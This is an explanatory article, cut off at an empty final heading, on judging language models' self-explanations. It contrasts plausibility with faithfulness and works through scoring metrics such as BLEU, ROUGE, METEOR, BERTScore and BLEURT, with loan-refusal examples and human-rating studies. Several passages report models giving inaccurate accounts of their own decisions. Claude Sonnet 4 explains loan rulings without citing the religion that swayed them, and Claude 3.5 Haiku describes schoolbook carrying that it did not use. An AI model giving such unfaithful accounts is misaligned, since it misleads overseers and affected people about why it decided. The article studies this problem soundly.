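# Evaluating model-generated explanations with embedding similarity and other automatic metrics

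## What is a model-generated explanation, and what would make it a good one?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, such as an answer to a question or a decision on a loan application. It can also produce reasons for its answer or decision, which Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Self-explanations are appealing partly because a patient or a loan applicant can read them without technical training, whereas the results of methods that analyze a network's internal computations require such training to understand.

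It is harder to tell whether such a text is good. Human raters can judge it, but their time costs money, and Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers often have them check only a small subset. Researchers score the rest automatically, most often by measuring how closely the model's text resembles one that a person wrote for the same case.

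Much research already relies on model-generated explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the assumption that the written steps show how the model really works. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

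### Before the answer or after it

A model can write its explanation before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, in which case researchers call the explanation post hoc. Sun writes the difference in probabilities. Let x be the input, y the answer and z the explanation, and read the upright bar as "given":

- post hoc: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- chain of thought: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

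A post hoc explanation is generated after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer. At best, it accurately reports what did. A chain of thought can shape the answer, but the model still conditions on the input x, so it can also produce the answer directly from x without using the written steps. Some systems blur this distinction by learning to produce the answer and explanation together.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can report on itself, arguing that it generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no separate information about how that process ran. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that self-explanations do carry some information about the model. In all 18 models tested, self-explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's answers to related questions, a property called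 simulatability. They also helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. But self-explanations were sometimes badly wrong, and 5 to 15% of them led every predicting model to the wrong guess.

### Learning from human explanations

Before models could explain themselves on request, researchers trained them on human-written explanations. The standard dataset is *e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018), which adds such explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

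Crowd workers first highlighted the words they thought essential and then wrote a sentence using them. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each test pair. Even these human explanations are an imperfect standard. The researchers graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand and estimated an error rate of 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for the entailment pairs, where workers tended to give only part of the reason.

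Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on small neural networks and graded the first 100 test explanations by hand. A network that predicted the label and then explained it had 84% label accuracy, and about 35% of its explanations were correct where the label was right. In the opposite design, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the best version. That version also had an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh individual input words as it writes, so the order was not the only change. Without attention, the share was about 50%.

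Crowd workers explained why a pair of sentences stands in a given relation, not why a model chose a label, and the two reasons can be completely different. Earlier researchers had trained a network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It still got 67% of the labels right, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" turn up mostly in contradictions. An explanation about sticks and hands would correctly describe the sentences but give a false account of how that network chose its label.

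### Plausibility and faithfulness

There are therefore two different standards for an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both standards to review the methods for explaining language models.

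An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and rejected the other. In both explanations it focused on the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, and each would seem reasonable if read alone. A single flipped pair might be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

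An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Camburu and colleagues describe an older text classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A faithful explanation of one of its decisions would be "this label, because the header contains the word Posting". This would look like a malfunction to a reader, even though it accurately describes how the classifier made the decision.

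Barez and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found features inside the network that did addition, alongside others that worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as children learn at school. A complete account would have included the lookup-table features and sounded odder.

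Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that a test of faithfulness must not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Raters do not know the model's reasons, or nobody would need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Correct answers supplied by people cannot be used to test faithfulness either, because they reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

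An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them off the wrong answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but false explanation for the model's real reasoning.

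They also argue that a method's faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Barez and colleagues similarly allow a faithful explanation to skip most of the computation, but it must identify the factors that mattered causally and correctly describe how they combined.

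### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model refuses one woman's application. A loan officer reads the same file and writes the reference explanation, which will serve as the standard: "refused because her debts are high relative to her income". The bank's engineers, however, know what caused the refusal. The model approves the loan if only her postcode is changed, but still refuses it if only her debts are lowered. Here are four explanations the model might have produced.

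| Candidate | Text | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "turned down because she owes too much for what she earns" | Yes | No |
| Negation | "refused because her debts are not high relative to her income" | No | No |
| Vague | "refused because of her overall financial profile" | Somewhat | No |
| Postcode | "refused because of the postcode she lives in" | Hardly | Yes |

The reference explanation would get a "No" in the last column, because the officer, who knew nothing about the model, wrote down why she would have refused the loan. A candidate that matched her sentence word for word would give the same false account. In practice, nobody can see the last column, so researchers look for scores that might stand in for it.

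### Embeddings, cosine similarity and rank correlation

To compare a candidate with the reference automatically, a program has to turn both into numbers. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or texts so that those used in similar ways get similar lists. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. For example, someone who has never seen the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is delicious with garlic and superb over rice will guess it is something like spinach.

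The simplest version lists how often a word occurs near other words. In text from Wikipedia, "information" occurs near "pie" 5 times, near "data" 3,982 times and near "computer" 3,325 times. For "digital" the counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "cherry" they are 442, 8 and 2. Neural networks learn shorter lists, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers with no clear individual meaning. Newer networks give the same word a different list in each sentence. BERTScore, a common score for comparing texts, uses these lists to match the texts piece by piece. Other networks produce a single list for a whole sentence.

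Cosine similarity measures how alike two such lists are. Think of each list as an arrow from the origin; the score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths |a| and |b| keeps frequent words, which have larger counts, from looking similar to everything. With the counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

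Suppose the embeddings in the loan example have two numbers each: (4, 3) for the reference, (3, 4) for the paraphrase and (0, 5) for the postcode explanation. Each arrow has length 5. The paraphrase scores (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, and the postcode explanation scores (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 15/25 = 0.6. The paraphrase is false and the postcode explanation is true, yet the paraphrase scores far higher. The score is still correct as a measure of similarity in meaning, because the paraphrase is closer to what the officer wrote.

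Researchers usually check a score like this against human ratings, often with Spearman's rank correlation. This measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the items, ignoring the sizes of the numbers, and runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. Suppose people rank the four candidates paraphrase, vague, postcode, negation, while an automatic score ranks them paraphrase, negation, vague, postcode. The ranks differ by 0 for the paraphrase, 1 for the vague text, 1 for the postcode explanation and 2 for the negation. With n items and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), here 1 − 6×6 / (4×15) = 0.4. Real studies need many more than four items. A score that matched the human order exactly would have a correlation of 1 but would still rank the postcode explanation, the only faithful one, third.

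### What a score can compare an explanation with

An automatic metric scores an explanation by comparing it with something else, and what the score measures depends on what that is. The most common choice is a text written by a person, which gives a narrow measure of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people explain the same decision in different ways, especially when the task is subjective. Two annotators deciding whether a post is hate speech may read it differently, and both may have sound reasons. Scoring against a single reference explanation treats one of these readings as the standard and penalises the other. In the loan example, comparison with a human-written reference favours the paraphrase.

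An explanation can also be scored against the model's behaviour. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so, as Sun stresses, every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions. A tester might change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. In the loan example, changing the debts leaves the refusal in place but changing the postcode reverses it, so the postcode explanation scores higher.

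The remaining option is an outside standard, such as a hypothetical law requiring lenders to tell applicants the specific and true main reason for a refusal. The vague explanation would fail because it is not specific. The paraphrase is specific enough but would fail because it is false, and a reader could not tell this from the wording alone. The postcode explanation would meet the requirement and give the applicant good grounds to challenge the decision.

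## How is an explanation scored against one written by a person?

Each score compares the model's explanation (the candidate) with one written by a person (the reference) and returns one number. The scores differ in what they count as a match. Researchers developed most of them for machine translation and summarization, where grading by hand is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation for one annual summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours.

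### Counting shared words

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It is based on precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. To account for word order, it also counts matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a word doesn't raise the score. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product) and lowers the result if the candidate is too short.

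In the loan example, the officer's reference explanation is "refused because her debts are high relative to her income". The paraphrase, "turned down because she owes too much for what she earns", shares only one of its 11 words, "because", with the reference. Its precision is 1/11 for single words and 0 for pairs, so the product of the precisions, and therefore the BLEU score, is 0. The vague explanation and the postcode explanation also get 0, because neither shares a run of three words with the reference. In *METEOR*, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) criticize BLEU for this and warn that its scores for single sentences can be meaningless. IBM designed BLEU for a whole test set, where the counts are added up before the precisions are calculated and zeros are rare. Smoothed versions exist for single sentences.

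ROUGE, which Lin designed for summaries, is based on recall, the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate:

ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (n-grams in the reference)

A variant called ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference, so their ROUGE-2 scores are equal. ROUGE-L gives 3/4 to the first, which has the right meaning, and 2/4 to the second. But it also gives 2/4 to "the gunman police killed", because it can count "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

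Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to be less strict about wording. It pairs up words in stages: identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally synonyms from a dictionary. Each word can have only one partner. From the pairs METEOR calculates precision P and recall R, and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

score = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

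A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. "The president spoke to the audience" forms two chunks when the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 2%. If no two matched words are adjacent, the penalty halves the score. Later versions of METEOR tune these constants to fit human ratings.

Here are the scores of the four loan explanations, with ROUGE-L calculated as recall:

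| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Negation | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Vague | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The paraphrase comes last or joint last in every column, although it means the same as the reference. The negation means the opposite but comes first because it adds only one word. METEOR's synonym matching does not help the paraphrase because it links single words, whereas "turned down" is two words for "refused", and "owes" is a verb where the officer used the noun "debts".

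This problem also arises with ordinary sentences. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The problem is probably worse for explanations than for translations, because two good translators have to convey the same content, while two people explaining a decision may give different reasons. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls BLEU "too harsh" for judging explanations and adds scores based on embeddings.

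### One vector for the whole text

The simplest embedding-based score uses a network called an encoder to turn each text into a single list of numbers, or vector, and then takes the cosine of the two vectors. In the loan example, which uses invented vectors, the paraphrase scored 0.96, although it shares only one word with the officer's explanation. Cheng and colleagues' encoder was Sentence-BERT, a version of the language network BERT that produces vectors for whole sentences.

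The cosine depends heavily on what the encoder records. *Speech and Language Processing* uses Wikipedia counts of how often "cherry" and "information" each occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" to calculate a cosine of 0.018 between the two words. Without the count for "pie", the cosine would be 0.90, because both words occur somewhat more often near "data" than near "computer". The same principle applies to modern encoders, which have hundreds of dimensions that nobody chooses by hand. An encoder trained mostly on news may treat two medical reasons as alike because it has learned little that separates them. To interpret a cosine of 0.8, a reader therefore needs to know which encoder produced it and what unrelated texts usually score with that encoder.

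A common way to get one vector for a text is to average the vectors of its words. This can hide the one word that matters. Suppose "debts" has the vector (1, 0) and "postcode" has (0, 1), so that their cosine is 0, and suppose that "refused", "because", "of" and "her" each have the vector (1, 1). The words of "refused because of her debts" then add up to (5, 4), and those of "refused because of her postcode" add up to (4, 5). Dividing by five to get the averages does not change the angle, so the cosine is

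(5×4 + 4×5) / (√41 × √41) = 40/41 ≈ 0.98

Two explanations that give unrelated reasons have a cosine similarity of almost 1 because they share four words that are not part of either reason. If those words counted a tenth as much, the similarity would fall to 0.53.

Averaging also discards word order. If each word always has the same vector, "police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" have the same average, so their cosine similarity is 1. Networks whose word vectors depend on the sentence reduce this problem, but a single vector still summarizes the whole text. If a longer explanation gives a main reason and several minor ones, the vector can hold less information about each.

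### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps the vectors of the individual words and compares them one by one. It first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a network gives each token a vector that reflects its context. Every token in one text is then matched to the most similar token in the other. Call the m reference tokens r₁ to rₘ and the n candidate tokens c₁ to cₙ. The three scores are:

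- recall: R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)
- precision: P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall measures how well the candidate covers the reference, and precision measures how much of the candidate the reference supports. F1, which most studies report, is high only if both are high.

Suppose the reference is "debts exceed income", the candidate is "owes more", and the cosines are the following invented numbers:

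| | owes | more |
|---|---|---|
| debts | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| exceed | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| income | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Recall is the average of the largest numbers in each row: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.77. Precision is the average of the largest numbers in each column: (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. F1 is then 2 × 0.77 × 0.85 / (0.77 + 0.85) ≈ 0.81.

The candidate does not mention income, yet "income" still contributes 0.6 to recall because BERTScore uses greedy matching. It matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, even if that one is already matched. Here, it matches both "exceed" and "income" to "more". METEOR would have left "income" unmatched. A missing reason therefore lowers a BERTScore by much less than its importance might suggest.

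Weighting the rare words can correct part of this. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weight called inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

A word that occurs in every reference has a weight of −log(1) = 0, and rarer words have higher weights. Recall becomes a weighted average. If the weights in the toy case were 2 for "debts", 1 for "exceed" and 3 for "income", recall would fall from 0.77 to (2×0.9 + 1×0.8 + 3×0.6) / 6 ≈ 0.73. In a set of loan refusals, "refused" would occur in nearly every reference and so would hardly count, while a rarer word such as "postcode" would count much more. But the weights are calculated from the references in one test set, so the same pair of texts can score differently in another test set.

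Raw BERTScores are also hard to read. Zhang and colleagues found that in practice they fill only a limited part of the cosine's range, possibly because of how the networks arrange their vectors. To find out what unrelated texts score, they paired up random sentences from the web, one million pairs for each language and network, and averaged the scores. This average is the baseline b, and they use it to stretch the scale:

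rescaled R = (R − b) / (1 − b)

They rescale P and F1 in the same way, so an average random pair scores 0 and identical texts still score 1. If the baseline is 0.83, a raw score of 0.909 becomes 0.079 / 0.17 ≈ 0.46. The pair is therefore a little under halfway from unrelated text to identical text, although the raw score looks like 91% of a perfect match. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems, so it only makes the scores easier to read. The baseline comes from random web sentences, whereas two explanations of different loan refusals share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They would score well above 0 even if their reasons had nothing in common.

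The choice of network matters here too. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve and recommended a large network called RoBERTa for English, with vectors from the layer that worked best on a set of translations from 2016. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) reports that, on translations into English, BERTScore's average correlation with human ratings was 0.73 using BERT and 0.77 using RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues chose these settings on translations, and the best ones for explanations could be different.

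### BLEURT, a score learned from ratings

BERTScore uses a trained network for its vectors, but people wrote the rule that combines them. With BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues replaced the rule as well. They gave BERT the reference and the candidate together and trained it to predict the rating that a person had given the candidate. If v is the vector that the network produces for the pair, the predicted rating is

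ŷ = Wv + b

where W and b are learned numbers (this b has nothing to do with the baseline above). Training adjusts them, along with the network itself, to make the average of (y − ŷ)² small, where y is the human rating.

There are often only a few thousand human ratings to learn from, so the researchers first trained the metric's network on data that needed no ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies by having another network fill in blanked-out words, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random. The metric's network learned to predict several properties of each original and its copy, including their BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one text entailed or contradicted the other. It then learned from the human ratings. When the researchers tested the prediction tasks one at a time, predicting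 BERTScore and entailment improved the final metric, while predicting BLEU and ROUGE made it worse.

A learned score can reflect things that nobody put into a formula. If raters give very low scores when the meaning is reversed, the network can learn to do the same, whereas BLEU always treats "not" as one word among many. But a learned score depends on which texts people rated. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BLEURT on poor translations and testing it on good ones, which imitates what happens as systems improve. Without the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT did worse than BLEU once the mismatch was large. With it, BLEURT fell behind the older metrics only in the most extreme case, when it was trained on incorrect translations and had to rank excellent ones.

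BLEURT's main ratings came from translated news, so when it is applied to a loan refusal without further training, it predicts roughly how a rater would have graded the text as a translation of the officer's sentence. A high score is some evidence of similar meaning, but the raters were never asked whether a reason was a good one. Further training can help. A version that had never seen translation ratings became competitive with the older metrics at scoring written descriptions of database entries after training on 836 rated examples. Someone would have to collect such ratings for explanations and repeat the work as models improved. A study that uses BLEURT should also state the version, since retraining changes the scores, whereas anyone can recalculate ROUGE by hand.

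### Reading scores that are nearly the same

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how researchers use these scores in practice. Its method, G-TEx, first uses a trained model's attention weights to identify the input words that seem to matter most to the model's choice of label. It then feeds connections between those words into a network that writes both a label and an explanation. The method aims to produce explanations that mention what the trained model used.

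The researchers built G-TEx on two fairly small language models, T5 and BART. They compared it with ordinary training and with a simpler method that lists the important words at the end of the input. To estimate how plausible the explanations would seem to users, they used BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standard implementation of BLEU with scores from 0 to 100. They also measured unfaithfulness by inserting adjectives into the input and checking whether the explanation mentioned an adjective that had changed the label. The table gives some of the results on e-SNLI, and its last column shows the share of all test items that failed this check.

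| Base model | Method | SacreBLEU | BERTScore | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Ordinary training | 15.4 | 0.894 | 17.7% |
| T5 | G-TEx, linked words | 16.4 | 0.908 | 11.0% |
| BART | Ordinary training | 15.7 | 0.906 | 22.5% |
| BART | Linked phrases listed in the input | 16.0 | 0.909 | 18.3% |
| BART | G-TEx, linked words | 16.4 | 0.909 | 15.7% |
| BART | G-TEx, linked phrases | 16.5 | 0.909 | 14.6% |

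G-TEx has a BERTScore of 0.909 with every kind of highlighted input on BART, and so does one of the simpler methods. Scores across all the methods range from 0.894 to 0.909, or from about 0.38 to 0.46 after rescaling with a baseline of 0.83. Rescaling makes the range look wider but cannot separate systems that tie. Yuan and colleagues report the variation over five training runs for unfaithfulness but not for the similarity scores, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 would hold in another run.

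These systems' explanations are about equally close to the crowd workers' on average, but they may still differ from one another in quality and content. Each score is an average over nearly 10,000 test pairs, so one system could do better than another on half of them and worse on the other half. Three systems with the same BERTScore, 0.909, also differed in faithfulness, failing the adjective check on 14.6%, 15.7% and 18.3% of items.

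Systems with higher similarity scores can also be less faithful. Yuan and colleagues also tested T5 on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. The two systems with the highest SacreBLEU scores, 16.0 and 15.3, also had the two highest rates of unfaithfulness, 28% and 33%. Ordinary training had a SacreBLEU score of 14.1 and an unfaithfulness rate of 25%. With BART on the same questions, the best version of G-TEx raised SacreBLEU from 12.5 to 17.9, but every system was unfaithful 100% of the time according to the adjective check.

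Part of the improvement on e-SNLI may also come from the model choosing the correct label more often. The reference explains the correct label, so if a model chooses "contradiction" where the answer is "entailment", even a perfect account of its choice will differ from the reference. With T5, G-TEx raised the share of correct labels from 84.5% to about 90%, which should raise the similarity scores even if the explanations for each label had not improved.

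Reporting several metrics helps because they may disagree about whether explanations have improved. Cheng and colleagues asked OPT-175B, a large language model, to explain what is wrong with false statements such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". In one setup, they first showed the model true versions of the statement, which a program had made by editing the false one word by word. Compared with showing no true versions, this raised BLEU from 1.88 to 3.37, but ROUGE barely changed and the Sentence-BERT score fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

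Comparing numbers across studies is even riskier. On e-SNLI, Cheng and colleagues report BERTScores of about 50 to 55 out of 100, while Yuan and colleagues report about 0.9 out of 1. Rescaling or a different network could produce such a gap, so it doesn't show that the newer explanations are almost twice as good. Cheng and colleagues report BLEU scores of about 4 to 6 for contradictions and 8 to 11 for entailments, while Yuan and colleagues report 15 to 17 for all three labels combined. Cheng and colleagues did not train their model on human explanations, whereas T5 and BART in the newer study had learned from the crowd workers' explanations and could pick up their phrasing. Some of the higher score may therefore come from matching the style of the reference.

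### Which reference, and how many?

Most of these scores can use more than one reference. METEOR compares the candidate with each reference separately and keeps the highest score. Lin recommends the same for ROUGE, and Sellam and colleagues did it with BLEURT. BLEU instead matches the candidate against all the references together. It is then unclear what share of several different texts a candidate should cover, which is one reason BLEU does not measure recall.

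Suppose a second officer in the loan example reads the file and writes "turned down because she owes more than she earns". Seven of these nine words occur in the paraphrase in the same order, so the paraphrase's ROUGE-L score against this reference is 7/9, or 0.78. Its final score rises from 0.10 to 0.78, although neither the paraphrase nor the bank's model has changed. Extra references make the score fairer to different wordings. They barely help the postcode explanation, because an officer who judges the file on its merits would have no reason to mention where the applicant lives.

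When an explanation is scored against several references and only the highest score is kept, adding a reference can never lower the result. A system with more references therefore has an advantage, so the number of references has to be the same in any comparison. The same problem arises when researchers want to know how well a person would score. If one of three references is used as the candidate, only two are left to compare it with. Lin therefore scores every system against each possible pair of references and averages the three results, so that people and systems are scored against the same number of references.

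The score also depends on who wrote the references and what instructions they were given. The e-SNLI workers had to use the words they had highlighted in the input, so a candidate that copies important words from the input has a good chance of matching. The ECQA references explain why the right option is right and why each wrong option is wrong. A model that gives only one sound reason for its answer will have low recall against these references, even if that reason fully explains its choice.

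References can also be worse than the texts they are used to judge. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the false statement is "A home is a place for violence" and the human explanation is "Safety and Security place is our home". Their system wrote that a home is for peace and so cannot be for violence, which is clearer and actually addresses the statement. A similarity score would still penalize it for differing from the human explanation.

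## How closely do the scores follow human ratings?

Researchers have tested similarity scores on explanations by calculating their rank correlation with human ratings of the same texts. The two main studies date from 2021 and 2022, before today's models. Their best overall correlations were 0.39 and 0.29.

### Explanations of three diagrams

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) introduced a collection of explanations called ExBAN. The researchers showed 85 people three Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and asked them to explain each one in their own words. In one diagram, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. In another, clouds affect both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can make the grass wet. Another 56 people then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness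 (how relevant the information is) and clarity. The researchers used explanations with top marks on both as the references.

Across all three diagrams, the rank correlation with informativeness was 0.39 for BLEURT, 0.37 for BERTScore, 0.13 for BLEU-4 (the usual BLEU) and 0.09 for METEOR. A version of BLEU that stops at pairs of words reached 0.33, so much of BLEU-4's weakness comes from counting matches of three- and four-word sequences. With only 142 explanations, chance could move a correlation of 0.39 by about 0.15 in either direction, so the order of the leading metrics is uncertain.

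Individual cases show that the scores follow human ratings only loosely. One explanation of how harvests and subsidies affect prices was rated 7 for both informativeness and clarity and had a BERTScore of 0.20. The garbled "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" had the same BERTScore, but raters gave it 2 and 1.5, respectively. Two explanations of the wet grass had identical BERTScores and BLEURT scores. Raters found both fully informative but gave one 7 for clarity and the other 3.

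People wrote all of these explanations, some with little effort, such as "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT." Current language models seldom write such fragments. Metrics can separate fragments from full sentences more easily than they can separate two fluent explanations, so the correlations may be lower for model-generated text. The raters could also check each explanation against the diagram, but nobody can look up a language model's reasons this way.

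The researchers also removed the explanations that raters disagreed about. They counted a rating of 5 or more as good and anything lower as bad, and dropped an explanation if the numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. An explanation with three ratings therefore stayed only if all three were good or all three were bad. This left 142 of the 250 explanations, so the correlations describe the explanations that were easiest to judge.

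### How far raters agree with one another

Even on the remaining explanations, agreement was modest. Clinciu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall alpha for informativeness was 0.377, ranging from 0.202 for the wet-grass diagram to 0.514 for the alarm diagram. Alpha for clarity was 0.319.

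Noisy ratings limit how well any metric can correlate with them. A standard correction from psychological testing gives a rough estimate of this limit. If one rater has a reliability of 0.377, the average of three has a reliability of 3×0.377 / (1 + 2×0.377) ≈ 0.64, and even a perfect measure of informativeness would correlate with that average at about √0.64 = 0.80. BLEURT's correlation of 0.39 is about half of this, so disagreement among raters explains less than half of the gap between BLEURT's correlation and a perfect one.

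Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that raters may hold different opinions of a text, or may share an opinion but use the scale differently, so that one person's 5 is another's 7. The researchers ask raters to explain their ratings in words, then use a language model to turn each rating and its explanation into a number based on a common rubric. This can correct for strict or generous raters but should preserve real differences of opinion.

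Using more raters also helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. *Acorn* (2024) provides human ratings of 3,500 explanations of commonsense questions, with separate ratings for different aspects of quality. Replacing one of five raters with a strong language model usually kept agreement among the raters the same or raised it slightly, which is one reason people are interested in LLM judges.

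### Thousands of explanations written by models

*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study, and it used explanations that models had written. Four models answered questions about images and explained their answers. The questions came from three datasets. VQA-X has simple questions about photographs, e-SNLI-VE replaces the premise in e-SNLI with a photograph, and VCR has questions about film stills that take common sense to answer.

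Raters first answered the question themselves, and the researchers discarded any rating that followed a wrong answer. Raters then said whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing yes (scored as 1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). Up to three people rated each of the 3,566 explanations. The sample contained only cases where the model had answered correctly, so differences in task accuracy cannot have produced the correlations.

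BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings over all the data, at 0.293. Squaring this gives 0.086, so BERTScore's ranks account for less than a tenth of the variance in the human ranks. If both the scores and the ratings follow bell curves, a score with this correlation puts two randomly chosen explanations in the same order as the human ratings about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

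The table compares the two studies. The ExBAN columns give correlations with ratings of informativeness and clarity, and the other columns give correlations with raters' judgements of whether the explanation justified the answer.

| Metric | ExBAN, informativeness | ExBAN, clarity | e-ViL, all | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
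| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The choice of dataset matters more than the choice of metric. Every metric does best on VQA-X and worst on VCR, where BLEU and ROUGE-L have no statistically significant relation to the ratings. Kayser and colleagues suggest that VCR explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. If the question is whether a girl in a picture is happy, one person may mention her smile and another that her team has just scored. Both explanations are good but have little in common. Many VQA-X explanations leave little room for variation. If someone is surfing, almost everyone will mention a wave and a surfboard, and an explanation that doesn't is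 probably wrong.

The overall correlation of 0.293 also slightly overstates how closely BERTScore follows human ratings. Its correlations on the three datasets average only 0.25. VQA-X explanations have both higher BERTScores and higher human ratings than the rest, so the overall correlation probably partly reflects the difference between easy and hard questions.

METEOR was the weakest metric for informativeness in ExBAN but almost tied for first in e-ViL. Only BERTScore ranked near the top in both. The studies therefore give some support for using embeddings rather than word overlap, but their metric rankings and correlations may not carry over to a new task.

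### What the ratings are about

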